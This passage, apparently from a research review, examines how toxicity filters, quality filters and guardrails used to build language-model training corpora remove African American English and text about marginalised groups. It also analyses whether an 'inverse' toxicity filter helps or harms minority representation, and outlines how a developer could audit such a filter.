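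The experiment probably understates the effect of the banned-word list in practice, because it removed single sentences, while the original C4 filter removes whole pages. It also covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence of how a filter treats a forum post by an unknown person.

### African American English in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues studied how much African American English remains in 12 open corpora and how those corpora portray it. Their dialect classifier labelled 0.18 percent of documents as African American English in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages. As with C4, many of the labelled documents contain no African American English, which weakens these figures.

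The banned-word list also changed which features of the language remained. Before filtering, the missing verb in sentences such as "he running" was the most common of the 17 grammatical features the researchers tracked. Afterwards, it was far less prominent. Some features are more common in certain regions or social classes, so the list may affect some speakers more than others.

Much of the text that survived filtering was a poor guide to how people speak. About 12 percent of the labelled documents in C4 shared at least eight consecutive tokens with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers thought 51 percent of the texts in which they found features of African American English were unlikely to have been written by another native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have a human author, and others were company posts imitating the language to sell something. Training on more text like this could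 teach a model a caricature of African American English.

The native speakers judged 28.9 percent of the texts remaining in C4 inappropriate for a language model to write and 24.5 percent stereotypical or harmful. These percentages are unreliable, because the speakers agreed only slightly more often than chance on appropriateness (a kappa of 0.19) and no more often than chance on stereotypes (−0.02).

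The researchers also ran 16 automated filters on 235,490 documents in African American English and the same number in White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English documents lower scores on average, which makes them more likely to be removed. This result is mostly about other kinds of filters, since only one of the 16, the classifier from Dolma, is a toxicity filter. Of the others, one checks whether a text is in English and 14 score its quality.

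The researchers chose documents to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4, the native speakers found African American English in fewer than a third of such documents. If the same is true here, the filters may have given low scores to many lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter ought to remove. The paper also reports average scores instead of removal rates, so it is unclear how much text a developer would lose at a realistic threshold.

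Another test used transcribed conversations, tweets and song lyrics, so the origin of each text was known. Eleven of the 16 filters gave conversations the best scores, and 12 scored tweets better than lyrics. These filters therefore don't reject every form of African American English. But everyday conversation rarely appears on web pages, so weakening a filter would mostly bring back lyrics and social media posts. A developer who wants more conversation would have to find new sources.

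It is also uncertain how many speakers of African American English want a model to write in it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A model may need to understand African American English well without using it.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended the question to guardrails, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and answers for unsafe content. They worry that the same groups disappear first from the training text and then from the conversation. They call this "epistemic erasure" because it affects whose knowledge and experience a model can pass on. "Epistemic injustice" is a philosophical term for wronging people as sources of knowledge.

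Four filters and three guardrails were tested on sentences from Common Crawl. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups. It leaves out a filter based on HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's banned-word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
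| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The paper's conclusion states that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Its figures support this for the guardrails and the banned-word list, but not for the other filters. The slur list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, and Dolma's classifier treated the groups almost alike.

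The researchers say they measured these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, which is why the rates are so high. This makes them hard to compare with the earlier audit, in which Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. Suppose the filters together flag 40 of 1,000 sentences about men, and Dolma's classifier flags 10 of those 40. They flag 80 of 1,000 sentences about women, and Dolma's classifier flags 20 of those 80. The classifier then flags sentences about women twice as often, but its rate among the flagged sentences is 25 percent for both groups, so the two audits' findings about Dolma can both be correct.

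The figures also conflict with the description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100 percent, but for men they add up to 77 percent. The researchers may have used different thresholds to choose the sentences and to calculate the rates. The large differences between groups may well remain after a correction, but the exact percentages need checking.

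The most extreme result is for sentences that mention Central Americans. The banned-word list flagged 99.3 percent of them and Llama Guard 95.9 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions. The paper treats this as erasure of a region. But rates this close to 100 percent could also mean that most of the sentences came from a few similar pornographic pages. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1 percent of the sentences, so they were probably not abusive in tone.

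Sexual content may explain much of the pattern for other groups too. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately with the banned-word list, which consists mainly of sexual terms, and only weakly with the hate filters. Together with the occupations in the earlier audit, this suggests that filters remove text about women and transgender people mainly because web pages about them are more often sexual, or because the filters treat ordinary mentions of sex and bodies as pornography. These explanations call for different remedies, and the flag rates alone can't distinguish them.

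Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences to check whether the flagged text should be removed. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those that the guardrails flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are more likely to be borderline, so these numbers don't mean that nine in ten removals are mistakes. The students also judged similar text differently. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services.

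### Hateful text about a group harms it too

A filter that removes text about a minority does not necessarily harm that minority. Classifiers associate group names with toxicity partly because people write a great deal of abuse about these groups. If a filter removes a thousand insults aimed at Muslims, an audit that counts mentions of the word "Muslim" will record a loss, though few Muslims would object to the removal.

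There is some evidence that a corpus's portrayal of a group affects models. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if models pick up prejudice from their training text. C4's articles from Al Jazeera had no such gap, so adding sources can also improve how a corpus portrays a group.

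Filters do remove some of the harmful material. Deas and colleagues found that native speakers judged the texts removed by the banned-word list to be inappropriate or stereotypical more often than the texts it kept. Quality filters are not a substitute for toxicity filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, the filter based on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences and about 90 percent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

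The people whose language a filter affects can also benefit from it. When Welbl and colleagues gave their models prompts in African American English, the strictest filter reduced average toxicity, as rated by humans, from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For White-aligned prompts, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Perspective still scored the filtered model as more toxic on African American English prompts than on White-aligned ones, but the human raters found no clear difference. These estimates are rough because there were only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect. The filter made the model worse at predicting African American English, but it probably also made the model less likely to insult someone who writes it.

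A filter is unfair to a group when it removes more of that group's harmless text than of other groups', so an audit should compare how often this text is removed for each group. The audits of web corpora instead count all removed text or all flagged sentences. Xu and colleagues' paired tweets and Welbl and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences come closer, but they measure effects on a model rather than what a filter removes from a corpus. A better audit would draw a random sample of web text by or about each group, have members of the group mark what is harmful, and run the filters on the rest. The low agreement among Deas and colleagues' native speakers suggests that such an audit would need many more than three judges.

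## What an inverse filter does to group representation and bias

An inverse toxicity filter keeps the harmless text about minorities that an ordinary filter often removes by mistake, but it also keeps the abuse aimed at them. Which effect matters more depends partly on what the filter discards, and nobody seems to have published a study of the discarded text. The only result directly about groups is the RepBias score of the inverse model that Longpre and colleagues trained on C4.

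### The RepBias result

RepBias, the share of toxic continuations after prompts that mention a gender, race or religion, was 3.9 ± 0.7 percent for the unfiltered model and 4.8 ± 0.8 percent for the inverse model. These 95 percent confidence intervals overlap.

Two models can differ even when their intervals overlap, so an interval for the difference itself is a better check. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(0.7² + 0.8²), or about 1.1, which makes the increase 0.9 ± 1.1 percentage points. The true change could range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 2 points, half the original rate.

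The choice of baseline affects the conclusion. The second listing of the unfiltered model has a RepBias score of 3.4 ± 0.6, which makes the increase 1.4 ± 1.0, a range that excludes zero. If both listings come from the same pretrained model, we can average them, and the increase is then about 1.2 ± 0.9. A real increase is likely, especially since the inverse model also wrote toxic text more often after harmless prompts. But none of these margins includes the variation between training runs.

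Perspective may also distort the comparison, because it tends to give high scores to text that merely names certain groups. Most of this error should cancel out, since both models continued the same prompts. But if the inverse model repeated the group's name more often, its score could rise without its text being any more hostile.

Longpre and colleagues publish only the overall average, with no results for separate groups, so a rise confined to one group would not be visible. Groups can differ widely from an overall average. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) tested 1,266 groups by giving Google's PaLM 2 a statement that a group was nice or not nice and repeatedly asking for a more toxic version. The model produced an average of 5.1 toxic versions per run overall, 3.5 for religious groups and 5.2 for ethnic groups. PaLM 2 had safety measures that a base model lacks, so these numbers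 don't predict how the inverse model would behave.

### How a group's share of the corpus changes

We can calculate the filter's effect on the amount of text about a group without training a model. Suppose text by or about the group makes up a share *p* of the corpus, measured in tokens, and a fraction *f* of that text scores below 0.06. The filter on C4 kept 92.2 percent of all tokens, so the group's new share is

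*p*(1 − *f*) / 0.922

If none of the group's text scores below 0.06, its share rises by a factor of 1/0.922, or 8.5 percent, which is the most any group can gain. If all of its text scores below 0.06, its share falls to zero. This can only happen to a group with at most 7.8 percent of the corpus, because the filter removes no more than that. Many minorities are well under this limit. The dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues used labelled only 0.11 percent of C4's documents as African American English, even before the banned-word list removed any.

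A group's share stays the same when *f* is 7.8 percent, the rate for the whole corpus. The two examples below use invented values of *p* and *f*. The first covers forum and news discussion that often names gay people, and the second covers shop listings and reference pages about a small ethnic group's crafts and villages.

| | Discussion naming gay people | Listings and reference pages |
|---|---|---|
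| Share before, *p* | 2% | 2% |
| Fraction scoring below 0.06, *f* | 1% | 50% |
| Share after | 2.15% | 1.08% |
| Relative change | +7.4% | −46% |

A group's share of documents can therefore rise only slightly, but it can fall sharply if the group appears mostly in bland text. A stricter inverse filter would allow larger gains. In the copy of C4 that Welbl and colleagues scored, 22 percent of documents had a toxicity score below 0.05, so removing them could raise a group's share by up to 28 percent.

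The formula also applies to different kinds of text about the same group. Text that scores 0.06 or more gains 8.5 percent in weight, whether it is a slur or a wedding announcement. Text below that cutoff loses weight, so the corpus can portray a group differently even if the group's total share hardly changes.

Suppose 15 percent of the text about a group is abusive, 65 percent mentions the group in passing, and 20 percent describes it calmly. If the filter removes half of the calm descriptions and no other text about the group, *f* is 10 percent and the group's share of the corpus falls by only 2.4 percent. But the ratio of calm description to abuse, measured in tokens, falls from 4:3 to 2:3. An audit that only counted mentions would show almost no change.

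### What is known about the removed text

In C4, the broad group of low-toxicity documents that Longpre and colleagues describe contains people's names about as often as the corpus overall, where 37 percent of documents contain one. So a good deal of low-scoring web text is about people. Documents that score below 0.06 may contain fewer names, since they are at the extreme low end of the scale.

Wikipedia is a likely source of calm text about groups, and it has the lowest average toxicity of any source in the Pile, at about 0.09. A minority of articles on subjects such as war and sex probably raise that average. If so, many other articles score below 0.06. C4 also includes Wikipedia pages, so an inverse filter could remove some of the corpus's most careful descriptions of a group.

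Longpre and colleagues report no audit of the removed text by group or dialect. They warn in their preprint that pretraining filters can make models serve underrepresented communities less well and "may introduce new biases", but they do not apply this warning to the inverse filter.

Others have repeated the advice without that check. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) mention the inverse filter in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, in the part of a developer checklist about whether a model will pick up toxic or hateful data. They say in one sentence that it can be more effective for identifying toxic language, but omit that the inverse model also wrote more toxic text, which developers reading that part presumably want to avoid.

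### Whether minorities gain or lose

The main argument for the inverse filter is that a classifier's mistakes do less damage. A harmless page about a gay couple may score 0.08 for toxicity while a similar page about a straight couple scores 0.03. An ordinary filter with a very low threshold would remove the first page and keep the second, and the inverse filter would do the opposite. Text in African American English should also mostly stay in the corpus, because Perspective tends to score it too high.

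The loss figures from Welbl and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their strictest filter kept roughly the text that an inverse filter discards, and filtering harmed predictions most for text about women and Hispanic Americans and for text in African American English. A model therefore seems to learn relatively little about these groups or this dialect from low-scoring documents, so removing those documents should harm its predictions for them less than for other groups and dialects. Nobody has tested this directly, and the effect of removing 8 percent of a corpus may be too small to notice.

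A developer can get much of this benefit by not filtering for toxicity at all. An unfiltered corpus also contains every harmless page that a classifier would wrongly flag, and the inverse filter raises the weight of those pages by at most 8.5 percent. More weight does not always help a group, because the filter would also give more weight to C4's song lyrics and companies' imitations of African American English.

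Hostile text gains just as much weight, and a recent experiment suggests that such text makes models more prejudiced. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models similar to BERT on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and other text. They removed the 3.39 percent of sentences that toxicity and hate-speech classifiers flagged, trained a new model on the rest and measured how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. The new model was clearly less biased than one trained on the full corpus, though slightly worse at language.

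They then trained another model after removing the same number of non-toxic sentences instead. Its language ability suffered about as much, but its bias fell less. The first model's improvement therefore came mainly from removing toxic text rather than from shrinking the corpus.

The second model also comes closest to testing how an inverse filter affects stereotypes, because removing non-toxic sentences raised the toxic share from 3.39 to 3.51 percent. The researchers do not report that this made the model more biased. However, the change was even smaller than the one on C4, and they did not specifically remove the least toxic sentences. Their tests also measure which sentences a model assigns higher probability, which often has little to do with how it behaves in an actual task.

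In a third version, Trhlik and colleagues had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. Bias fell surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting model added biases of its own, but stereotypes may also do much of their harm even when phrased politely. If so, some of the calm text that an inverse filter removes may be prejudiced too, and losing it would not harm the groups it describes.

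*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* objects that ordinary toxicity filters make the data less diverse and leave the model with an incomplete picture of the world. The same objection applies to an inverse filter, which removes text from the other end of the scale. The calm descriptions it removes would depend on the classifier's biases. If the word "gay" raises a page's toxicity score and the word "Norwegian" does not, an encyclopedia entry about gay people is more likely to stay in the corpus than one about Norwegians.

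The case that the inverse filter helps minorities looks weak. Any benefit over an unfiltered corpus can only be small, and nobody has observed one in a model, whereas the RepBias result is some evidence of harm.

### Whether better identification is fairer

The inverse model was slightly better on average at telling toxic text from harmless text, but it was not necessarily fairer, because AUC-ROC can rise even when false alarms on one dialect increase. Suppose a classifier scores ten posts in two dialects before and after a change to its pretraining text, and a moderator removes every post that scores 0.5 or more.

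| Posts | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect A, harmless | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Dialect A, toxic | 0.9, 0.55 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Dialect B, harmless | 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.2 |
| Dialect B, toxic | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.6 |

Among the 24 pairs of one toxic and one harmless post, the toxic post scores higher in 21 before the change and 23 afterwards, so AUC-ROC rises from 0.88 to 0.96. The moderator also catches all four toxic posts instead of three. But it now removes two of the three harmless posts written in dialect B, where it previously removed none, while the number it removes in dialect A falls from one to none.

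Calculating AUC-ROC for each dialect wouldn't reveal the problem. For dialect B it is 0.83 both times, because most of the scores went up but their order stayed the same. The moderator could fix the problem by raising the threshold to 0.7, which would spare every harmless post and still catch three toxic ones. But to see the need for this, the moderator has to count false alarms separately for each dialect.

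The inverse filter could make a model either more or less likely to mistake harmless text for abuse. Training on slightly more harmless text in African American English may teach the model not to flag the dialect as abusive. But the model also trains on slightly more abuse that names minorities, and may learn to treat the names of those groups as a sign of abuse.

The test labels are another difficulty, because annotators sometimes mistake African American English for rudeness. Longpre and colleagues finetuned and tested each model on labels from the same dataset, so a model that predicts those labels more accurately may partly be better at reproducing the annotators' mistakes. This is a particular concern for Social Bias Frames, where annotators judged real social media posts.

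ToxiGen gives the best hint about fairness, because all its statements are about minority groups. The inverse model's score on it hardly changed, so the filter had little effect on how well the model separates hateful statements about minorities from harmless ones. False-alarm rates for each of the dataset's 13 groups would be much more informative, but only the original team could calculate them for this model.

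### An audit of the filter and the model

A developer can audit an inverse filter before training anything. The developer scores the corpus with whichever classifier replaces Perspective and marks the least toxic 7.8 percent of the tokens, then draws a random sample of documents by or about each group and checks what fraction of each sample falls in the marked part. If that fraction is around 8 percent, estimating it to within one percentage point takes roughly 2,800 documents per group. This takes little work because software does the scoring.

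Finding the documents is harder. The name matching in *What Are They Filtering Out?* relies on a database that overrepresents men and Westerners, and it misses anyone a text refers to only as "she" or "a Nigerian". Trhlik and colleagues counted keywords for each group, which catches many of these mentions but doesn't measure how the text portrays people.

Native speakers of African American English can check a dialect classifier's output. The three who worked with Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a text had features of the dialect (kappa 0.75) and on whether a native speaker had probably written it (0.62), but not on whether it was harmful.

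Members of each group should then sort some of the documents into abuse, passing mentions and calm descriptions, without seeing the scores. Calculating *f* for each kind would show whether the filter mostly removes the calm descriptions.

Repeating this with a second classifier would be wise, because classifiers can label the same text differently. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, the tool profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier labeled hateful. Two classifiers could differ just as much on which documents are the least toxic.

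The rest of the audit requires two models, one trained on the inverse-filtered corpus and one trained on a corpus from which the developer removed the same amount of text at random. The most obvious harm to chatbot users would be more abuse in the output. The developer can measure this with RepBias prompts, reporting each group separately and having people judge some of the continuations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 3.9 to 4.8 percent, the developer needs about 8,000 continuations per group from each model, and more if continuations of the same prompt resemble each other. An audit with only a few hundred per group would probably miss a rise of this size.

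Unequal moderation affects whether people's posts stay online, even if they never use the model themselves. To test for it, the developer should finetune both models as classifiers and compare their false alarms at the threshold the moderator will use. Xu and colleagues' paired tweets are well suited to this comparison. Because a classifier that flags nothing raises no false alarms, the audit should also count the abuse against each group that the classifiers miss.

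Poorer coverage would be harder for users to notice. A model that has read fewer reference pages about a small ethnic group may give vague or wrong answers about its history, and a user who knows little about the subject can't tell. Longpre and colleagues found that the inverse model did 0.4 percent better on Wikipedia questions, but a loss on a few dozen questions would barely change an average over thousands. To detect such a loss, the developer would need questions about each group, including the small ones that appear mostly in bland text.

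Training the models accounts for much of the expense, so a small-scale trial could come first. Trhlik and colleagues needed about 30 hours of GPU time per model, compared with more than 500 for the original BERT. At that scale, a team could try an inverse filter at several strengths and repeat each run with different random seeds. Such a trial would measure stereotypes but not abusive output, because these models fill in missing words rather than write continuations.

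Bias and language ability tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.75 across the 16 standard models that Trhlik and colleagues compared. A small increase in bias might therefore mean only that the inverse filter had produced a model with better language ability, so the team should measure both.
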